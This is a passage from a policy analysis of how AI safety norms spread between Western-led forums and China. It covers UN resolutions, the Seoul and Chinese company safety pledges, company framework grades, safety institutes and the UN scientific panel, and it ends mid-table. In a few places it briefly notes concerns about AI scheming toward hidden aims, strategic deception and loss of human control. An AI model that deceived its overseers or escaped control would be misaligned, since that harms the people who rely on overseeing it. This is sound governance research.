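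The US-led resolution contains very little of the Bletchley Declaration's distinctive content, although the United States had signed the Declaration less than five months earlier. It never mentions frontier AI or catastrophic harm, and refers to "advanced" AI systems only once, in a clause on sharing information. Human oversight in the resolution mainly protects people harmed by automated decisions, for example someone refused a loan. Neither resolution raises the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system, which both the Declaration and China's Global AI Governance Initiative had addressed in some form.

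In July China asked mainly for practical help. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages richer countries, and developing countries that are able to, to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so no company is required to share its technology. The resolution also asks the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources" and therefore without new funding, on the difficulties that developing countries face.

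China dropped or softened much of its 2023 Initiative in this resolution. The "equal rights" of all countries to develop AI became "equal opportunities", with respect for intellectual property. A demand that developers release technology as open source became advice to consider the benefits and risks of doing so. The complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" became a general concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. The resolution also repeatedly uses the term "human rights", which does not appear in the Initiative. These changes look like concessions to get everyone's agreement, though China may have made some of them before negotiations began.

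### The definition that did travel

The Chinese-led resolution says that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and explains the phrase almost exactly as the American-led one does. Both list the same eleven stages in the same order for the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". Both then call for AI that is human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of human rights and international law. The Chinese-led resolution leaves out the last three items of the American-led list: privacy, an orientation towards sustainable development, and responsibility.

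This passes four of the five tests for diffusion. The March text came first, the list of life-cycle stages is too specific to be a coincidence, and the July resolution reaffirms 78/265 by number. A common source is also unlikely, because UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation divides up the life cycle differently. However, the definition passed between sponsors within one venue. UN diplomats habitually reuse wording that the membership has already accepted to avoid renegotiating it, so China may have reused the definition for convenience.

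China's July resolution repeats the definition but not the practical measures. It has no clauses on testing before deployment, reporting incidents or monitoring risk. It also replaces the American-led text's list of harms, which ranged from discrimination to accidents, with the phrase "potential risks and challenges". Its narrower subject is a fair explanation, since a resolution on training and infrastructure need not repeat every safety clause. Even so, a government that relied only on the July text would learn that AI should be safe but little about how to make it safe.

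The Chinese-led resolution gives more prominence to the call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In the American-led resolution, the phrase appears in the middle of a long paragraph on the private sector. China gave it a separate paragraph addressed to the whole international community, and Fu drew attention to it when the Assembly adopted the resolution. China can use the word "non-discriminatory" to argue against American export controls on chips.

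### Why both resolutions leave out military AI

The American-led resolution limits its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to systems "in the non-military domain". The Chinese-led resolution states that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.

The simplest reason is that the Assembly handled both drafts under an agenda item on economic and social affairs, while governments discuss weapons in a separate Assembly committee and in arms-control talks. Fu argued along these lines in July. According to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*, he said that military AI mattered too, pointed to China's part in negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, and supported a possible General Assembly resolution on them.

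Excluding military uses also made consensus far easier, because neither power had to discuss its own armed forces to endorse the other's text. But the exclusion leaves a gap, because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model, and neither resolution specifies which rules apply to the model in that case.

### Capacity-building after July 2024

Capacity-building was part of international AI policy before China's resolution. G20 ministers stressed it in 2019, UNESCO's members accepted a duty of solidarity in 2021, and the Bletchley signatories endorsed capacity-building in 2023. The American-led resolution has a seven-part paragraph on assistance to developing countries. China gave the subject a resolution of its own and then kept working on it. South Centre (2024), a think tank set up by developing countries, described the July text as aiming both at capacity-building and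 at AI that is ethical, equitable and beneficial to all.

China and Zambia followed the resolution with a high-level meeting on the subject, which UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* describes as an effort to help member states understand AI and share its benefits. On 3 December 2024 they launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of UN members. Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, France and Britain, attended the first meeting, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, though attendance does not necessarily indicate support.

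Lingua Sinica, a site on Chinese-language media, is more wary of the Group. It notes that China, in proposing the Group, rejected "a single set of values" as the standard for AI governance, and that "friendship" in Chinese diplomacy usually implies accommodating Beijing's core interests. The warning has some merit, but the name alone is weak evidence, because governments of all kinds form groups of friends at the UN, and the G7's Hiroshima Process also has one.

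The Group's later work was mostly meetings and training. A side event at UN headquarters in May 2025 drew over 100 representatives from more than 70 countries and international organisations, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025). Covering the event for China Daily, Zhang (2025) described Chinese training and cooperation as expanding across the Global South. China would probably have offered some of this anyway, since it had promised assistance in its 2023 Initiative.

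In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, member states also asked Secretary-General António Guterres to find voluntary ways to fund capacity-building. His July 2025 report set out the aim of giving every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

China's resolution explains at most part of this. The Compact's request, set out in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, draws on a proposal for a global AI fund from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which had begun work before either resolution existed. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, reproduced by Digital Watch, cited both resolutions and found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Those countries had their own reasons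 to demand help and a say, whoever sponsored the text.

Funding has been much slower to arrive than statements of support. In February 2026 Guterres told the New Delhi summit that he was seeking $3 billion for the fund. UN News (2026) quoted him as calling this less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-backed training network, but Guterres had yet to present his recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained on the Russian draft that November because, it said, poorer countries still had no secure funding to take part in the next UN dialogue on AI.

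Within about a year, a popular norm with a determined sponsor gained a standing group, a place in a major UN agreement and an official financing report, but after more than two years it still lacked its main fund. Safety norms require more from the countries that develop advanced AI, so slower progress on them would not be surprising. If they also changed little conduct, they would be no different in that respect from a norm that nearly everyone supports.

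### Agreement, or a cheap signature?

Fu presented the two resolutions as a sign of real convergence. He called them complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building, and said he looked forward to closer cooperation with Washington (Fortune, 2024). The texts partly support him, since China adopted the American-led definition of trustworthy AI and the American draft already included help for poorer countries.

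BNN Bloomberg described two adversaries competing to write the rules and to cast each other as a destabilising force. On this view, each power signed the other's resolution because opposing a text with over 100 sponsors would have offended the countries it was courting, and signing committed it to nothing. Both signed late, which fits this reading, as does Fu's use of the same occasion in July to attack proposed American curbs on investment in Chinese AI.

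The United States' later behaviour makes its 2024 position look shallow, or at least dependent on the administration in office. American diplomats attended the Group of Friends' launch in December 2024. But in February 2026, under a new president, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reported. America's own resolution had acknowledged that the UN "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI. The United States also opposed several UN drafts on development that November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), so its objections went well beyond AI. None of these votes was on capacity-building as such.

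Beijing has been more consistent, but mainly in supporting its own resolution. It co-chaired the Group, offered training and nominated a centre for the UN network, which also win it goodwill and customers in developing countries. It has built nothing comparable at the UN to support the American-led resolution's clauses on testing and incident reporting. Signing on to that resolution in March 2024 is therefore poor evidence that China accepted those clauses as a norm. Evidence of that has to come from what Chinese companies, regulators and research institutes did afterwards.

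## Company safety pledges and safety institutes: from Seoul to Beijing

Outsiders can check a company's safety promise more easily than a government's endorsement of "trustworthy AI", because the company commits to specific actions, such as publishing a plan or testing a model. Companies made two sets of such promises in 2024, one at the AI summit in Seoul and another seven months later through a Chinese industry body. China then launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley Park. If any safety norm passed directly from the summit series to China, the evidence should be in these pledges and institutes.

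### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the second AI summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. The UK government highlighted the Chinese and Emirati signatures in its press release, presumably because they made the pledge look global.

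AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text of the companies' pledges. The companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

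Suppose a company decides that its model must never give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would test the model for that ability, add safeguards if the model had it, and test again. If the safeguards kept failing, the company would have to withhold the model or stop developing it. Each signatory had to publish its plans for such cases in a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before France hosted the next summit in February 2025.

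The companies kept a good deal of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its model has crossed one. It can also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the promise to publish frameworks but expressed regret that the companies had not mentioned scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, or the risks of using powerful models internally to develop more AI.

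China's government did not join the intergovernmental texts agreed at Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as parties to the leaders' declaration. A larger group of 27 countries and the EU agreed in a ministerial statement to work towards shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Zhipu had promised to set thresholds for its own models, but its government took no part in the plan to define them jointly.

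The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records more companies added on 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories in all. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that two of the newcomers, the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

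### The Chinese companies' own list

In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, released a separate set of safety commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first 17 companies to sign, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. Zhipu was the only one of the 17 that had also signed at Seoul.

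Coverage had been a weakness of the Seoul list. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that its organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu agreed. After December 2024, most companies building powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two lists.

The lists overlap a good deal, but not in the parts that would restrict a company most.

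| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By experts before each release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance |
| Transparency | Report capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses | Report capabilities, limitations and fields of use |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
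| Thresholds | Define intolerable levels of severe risk, with examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping condition | Do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below the thresholds | None |
| Open-source release | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Published framework | By the next summit | None required |

In red-teaming, experts attack a model to find out how it fails. Under the Seoul commitments, they look for severe threats, and a chatbot that helps design a pathogen would be a central case. The Chinese list covers more models because it is not limited to frontier AI, but it gives priority to ordinary reliability, so its testers would focus more on a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose.

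The Seoul signatories' main security concern was theft of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because a thief can remove the safeguards. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so theft matters less to them. This may be why the AIIA focused on data and infrastructure, and why only the Chinese list mentions open-source release.

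A "risk baseline" is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a threshold. Under the Chinese wording, baselines should suit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), but companies do not have to define severe risks, publish their baselines or take any specific action when a model fails to meet them.

### How much came from Seoul?

Singer concluded that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because the two lists make similar promises, sometimes in identical language. The Seoul list came first, and Chinese companies could plausibly have brought its ideas into the later one. Zhipu signed both lists, and other Chinese companies knew of the Seoul text because the organisers had approached them.

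The common-source test weakens this conclusion somewhat. The G7's code of conduct of October 2023 had already covered testing, public reporting and the protection of models, so much of what the Chinese list shares with Seoul was already established good practice. Given the timing and the contacts, Seoul probably did prompt the Chinese pledge, but the AIIA reduced to a baseline or left out Seoul's main additions, the thresholds and the promise to stop.

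Singer suggests an economic reason. Beijing wanted AI to stimulate growth, and after its earlier crackdown on technology companies it did not want to appear to be overregulating them again. This would be localisation in Acharya's sense.

Existing law is a poor explanation for why Chinese companies' voluntary commitments lack thresholds for stopping. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments, but these focus mainly on politically sensitive content, according to Singer and colleagues. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. The AIIA's promise on red-teaming therefore went beyond the law.

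Singer also points out that AIIA pledges can shape later regulation. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge that later formed a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies may therefore have more reason than American ones to treat a voluntary pledge as a sign of what the government will require.

01.AI and MiniMax signed the Chinese list in December 2024 and the Seoul commitments two months later. That is the reverse of the order we would expect if they had simply copied the Seoul commitments at home, and the domestic pledge may have made the foreign one easier to accept.

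The Chinese list changed again in July 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions relaunched it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The new version was published by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains a new commitment to international cooperation and a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". But the revision dropped a promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, the 2024 list's only reference to loss of control. The new list still had no thresholds for severe risk and no stopping condition. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer abroad, was missing from this second round (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*).

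### Who has kept the promises

The most systematic comparison of the companies' conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, including the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Signed the 2024 Chinese list | Published a safety framework | Grade for risk assessment | Overall grade |
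|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Yes | No | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Yes | No | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | F | F |

Five of the seven Seoul signatories in the table have published a framework. The two that have not are Zhipu, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. It also described compliance elsewhere as patchy, so the failures are not limited to China.

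The Western frameworks are weaker evidence of Seoul's influence than they appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety plans in May 2024, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, so for them the summit mostly endorsed existing practice. Meta and xAI are more likely to have changed their conduct because of the pledge. Legal pressure has since become important even for them, as the Future of Life Institute links the recent round of new and fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in United States and EU law. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) records that Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025 and updated it the following April. That is more than the Seoul text required, but the law may explain it equally well.

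The graders also found many of the frameworks weak. Some lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker, although the Seoul signatories had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". xAI has no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release.

Western companies have retreated furthest on the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do, a condition the Seoul text does not contain. Companies understandably worry that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, but they had the same worry when they signed. The AIIA omitted the stopping rule in 2024, and by 2026 the rule was losing support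 among the companies that had first accepted it.

These grades have limits. The institute favours strict controls, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey it offered companies to fill gaps in the public record. A company that says little may be doing more than outsiders can see. But that does not excuse unpublished frameworks, because the companies had promised to publish them.

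Zhipu lacks a framework, but it answered the survey, and the graders found it more open than its Chinese peers. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. No corporate leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. But the graders criticised Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for relying on government guidance, which they called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

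### Tests of Chinese models

In China, state-backed institutions have published more tests for dangerous capabilities than the companies that signed the pledges have. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, released a framework for managing frontier risks. They also published an analysis that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, earlier Chinese work had included little on strategic deception by models or on their potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

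The Shanghai laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the work was new to the laboratory. This is stronger evidence of transfer than any phrase shared by the two company lists. The norm that spread was a technical practice, and it reached researchers rather than the companies' decisions about which models to release.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is closer to the companies because it also runs the AIIA's secretariat. In July 2025 it published safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, all signatories of the Chinese list. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI, political scientist Jeff Ding's translation newsletter. Most of CAICT's results are anonymous, so the public often cannot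 tell which company has a problem. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the coding models in CAICT's tests lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

CAICT seems less worried about loss of control. In a 2025 report, it accepted that highly advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That ranking is consistent with CAICT's revision of the company commitments a few months earlier, which added misuse and removed "uncontrollable elements". CAICT has since moved somewhat closer to the concerns of the Seoul commitments. In February 2026, it added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

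Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. A staged release can let a developer find problems before everyone has access, which is the kind of caution the Seoul signatories promised, but this does not show that Zhipu acted because of Seoul. Concordia AI's own monitoring of the models had mixed results. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

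### Chinese technical guidance

Companies in China also receive guidance from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national body for cybersecurity standards. TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, between the Seoul summit and the AIIA pledge. The framework's stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2023, a Chinese official had proposed the Initiative to the committee as a guide for standards.

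That gives the framework a clear Chinese source for some of its content, but not all. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described it as China's first such framework to treat frontier risks substantially, a category the Initiative does not contain. The additional material could have come from the Bletchley Declaration, Chinese scientists, or both. Singer observes that a policy idea in China needs distinctively Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy. An official statement that a text implements a Chinese initiative is therefore poor evidence that nothing in it came from abroad.

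TC260 issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The committee now warned that open-source models could make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought significant because open release is a strength of Chinese industry. The committee proposed little in response, only that developers do more to assess how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. The new version also discussed AI's effect on jobs at greater length.

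Chinese and foreign observers both described version 2.0 as moving closer to international practice. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) called it aligned with global trends, and a Chinese professor told China Daily (2025) that its emphasis on labelling and tracing AI-generated content matched American and European approaches. Labelling is weak evidence of transfer, though, because China's 2022 deepfake rules already required conspicuous labels on synthetic content. The warning about open-source misuse is a better candidate, because foreign safety researchers had pressed a similar concern for years and the warning runs against a Chinese commercial interest.

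Concordia AI reported that TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026. The framework is non-binding guidance for companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that this suits the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, because it can stay influential through TC260's updates without issuing new binding rules.

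In 2026 TC260 added the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications, which it calls a "principle-based and reference technical document". Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the drafters, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Under the guidelines, developers and service providers should build in ways for people to supervise, correct and interrupt AI at key stages, and should prepare for emergencies. Users should avoid becoming emotionally dependent on it. The guidelines cover applications rather than the dangerous capabilities of the underlying models, so a company could follow them without setting the kind of risk thresholds that companies pledged to set in Seoul.

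Their insistence on human control also has a domestic precedent. Singer and colleagues recount that in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, an advisory body to China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain always under human control. The Chinese guidance thus combines older domestic ideas about control and content with newer material on frontier risk that may have come partly from abroad.

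### The safety institute as a copied form

The British and American institutes were the first of their kind. They test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and study how developers might show that a system is safe. Britain's institute received about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

Other governments adopted looser versions of the idea. Ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by February 2025, according to Singer and colleagues. Canada, France and India spread the work across existing organisations instead of building new ones. France and India did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced theirs. By the time China joined, "safety institute" could refer to quite different arrangements.

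Singer and colleagues trace China's counterpart to the safety institutes to the people who advocated for it. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference responded enthusiastically when the American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. CnAISDA launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its best-known advocates were Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Yao and Xue had already worked with Western scientists on statements about AI risk.

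There is very good evidence that the idea of a safety institute spread to China from Britain and the United States. The British and American institutes came first, no earlier model explains all the institutes, and known individuals carried the idea to China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* reports that the official list of Paris side events described CnAISDA as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

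China mainly adopted the safety institute's international role. CnAISDA represents China in discussions with foreign counterparts and advises the government, but it does not test models itself. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff or budget, and its website was only in English. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, some of which do run tests. Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose one of them. Singer and colleagues think officials supported it mostly because they wanted to take part in global discussions, while the experts involved were sincerely worried about catastrophe. Either motive could produce the same organisation, but only the experts' worry would lead it to restrain Chinese developers.

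CnAISDA's founding document goes further than the company pledges, proposing scientific agreement on red lines and referring to "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The English version says governments and scientists should "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose such risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警), with no word for "thresholds". The organization's English name also puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts it after. Foreign readers therefore see a text somewhat closer to the Seoul commitments than Chinese readers do.

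### Why China is outside the network

The institutes formed an international network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists its founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. No public document explains China's absence, but the history of the membership accounts for much of it. Every founder except Kenya came from the same group of ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan on the second day at Bletchley Park and later agreed to the Seoul Declaration. China had been outside that group from the start, and it had no national institute until three months after the network's launch.

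American policy made a later invitation harder. Officials and legislators in Washington worried that technical cooperation might improve China's military capabilities, and in March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. China also had reasons to keep its distance, since it has traditionally preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations. In its founding document, CnAISDA tried to combine the UN and the safety institutes, with the UN as the central platform and the institutes in an active supporting role.

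The network that China might have joined has changed. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out that the new name omits "safety".

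Since the renaming, the members have continued their technical work by meeting in Seoul and publishing a document on best practice in evaluation, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. But the new name reflects the narrower purpose of agreeing on how to measure AI systems rather than on how much danger is acceptable. In the United States, it is also unclear who would act on the measurements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that a new evaluation process under a June 2026 executive order is voluntary and contested.

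A narrower technical agenda might be easier for China to join, since comparing test methods commits nobody to a stopping rule. Outside the network, Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations. CnAISDA may not remain the Chinese partner in such work, however. When China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, Geopolitechs expected the new body to replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad.

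## Scientific assessment: from the summit report to the UN panel and Global Dialogue

China has stayed outside the network of safety institutes, but it has had a place in the summit series' scientific work from the start. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, reviews the research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to do similar reviews and a yearly Global Dialogue at which governments hear its findings. If the panel grew out of the summit report, a whole institution has moved from a venue with about 30 invited countries to one that includes every UN member.

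### The report from Bletchley Park

Yoshua Bengio chairs the summit report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Governments nominate a separate panel of advisers. The panel's members first came from the countries that Britain had invited to the summit, plus the EU and the UN, according to a UK government announcement a few months after Bletchley. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice updated in July 2025, lists later nominees, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China and a Department of Commerce lawyer for the United States. The nominees also agree to promote the report's findings in their own countries, so each could help spread safety norms.

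The advisers comment on drafts but cannot block anything. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition, published in February 2026, that the independent team had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the best-known body of this kind, line by line. A government that nominates an adviser is therefore willing to take part but may not accept the findings.

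Twenty-nine countries, still including China, nominated an adviser for the second edition, but the United States no longer did. Bengio said that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. China's involvement also included Andrew Yao, one of the scientists behind its counterpart to the safety institutes, who was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who was in the writing group.

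The second edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable general-purpose AI. They narrowed the scope to complement the UN panel, which had not yet met.

Their central idea is an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report gives an example from 2025, when several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, without knowing how large the danger was.

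### Resolution 79/325

The UN panel originated separately from the summit report. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue in its 2024 report. Member states accepted both in the Global Digital Compact, and Spain and Costa Rica then led negotiations on the details.

Those negotiations also limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. The United Nations draft of 17 July applied the limit directly to the panel and the Dialogue, and it stayed in the final text. The drafts do not show who asked for the change. The panel has since concluded that it cannot assess autonomous weapons, or the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this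 concerns the military.

The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), creates a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe the likely effects of a policy but should not tell governments to adopt it.

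The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly catalogue. The United States could have forced a vote. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Donald Trump was already president, so a change of administration cannot explain why the United States did not force a vote on the panel in August but opposed it six months later.

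More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. His list had 19 women and 21 men, UN News reported. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist, according to NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. The list also includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, although the US government voted against it.

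That vote took place in February 2026 at the request of the United States. The General Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and the remaining 72 members not voting. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel had not yet produced any scientific work, so her objections did not concern its science.

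WTOP (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. They wanted different things from the panel. The EU stressed scientific excellence and independence. Britain urged the members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest.

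### Two reports compared

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July, after one meeting in person and more than 60 online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* is therefore a quick survey of existing research, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
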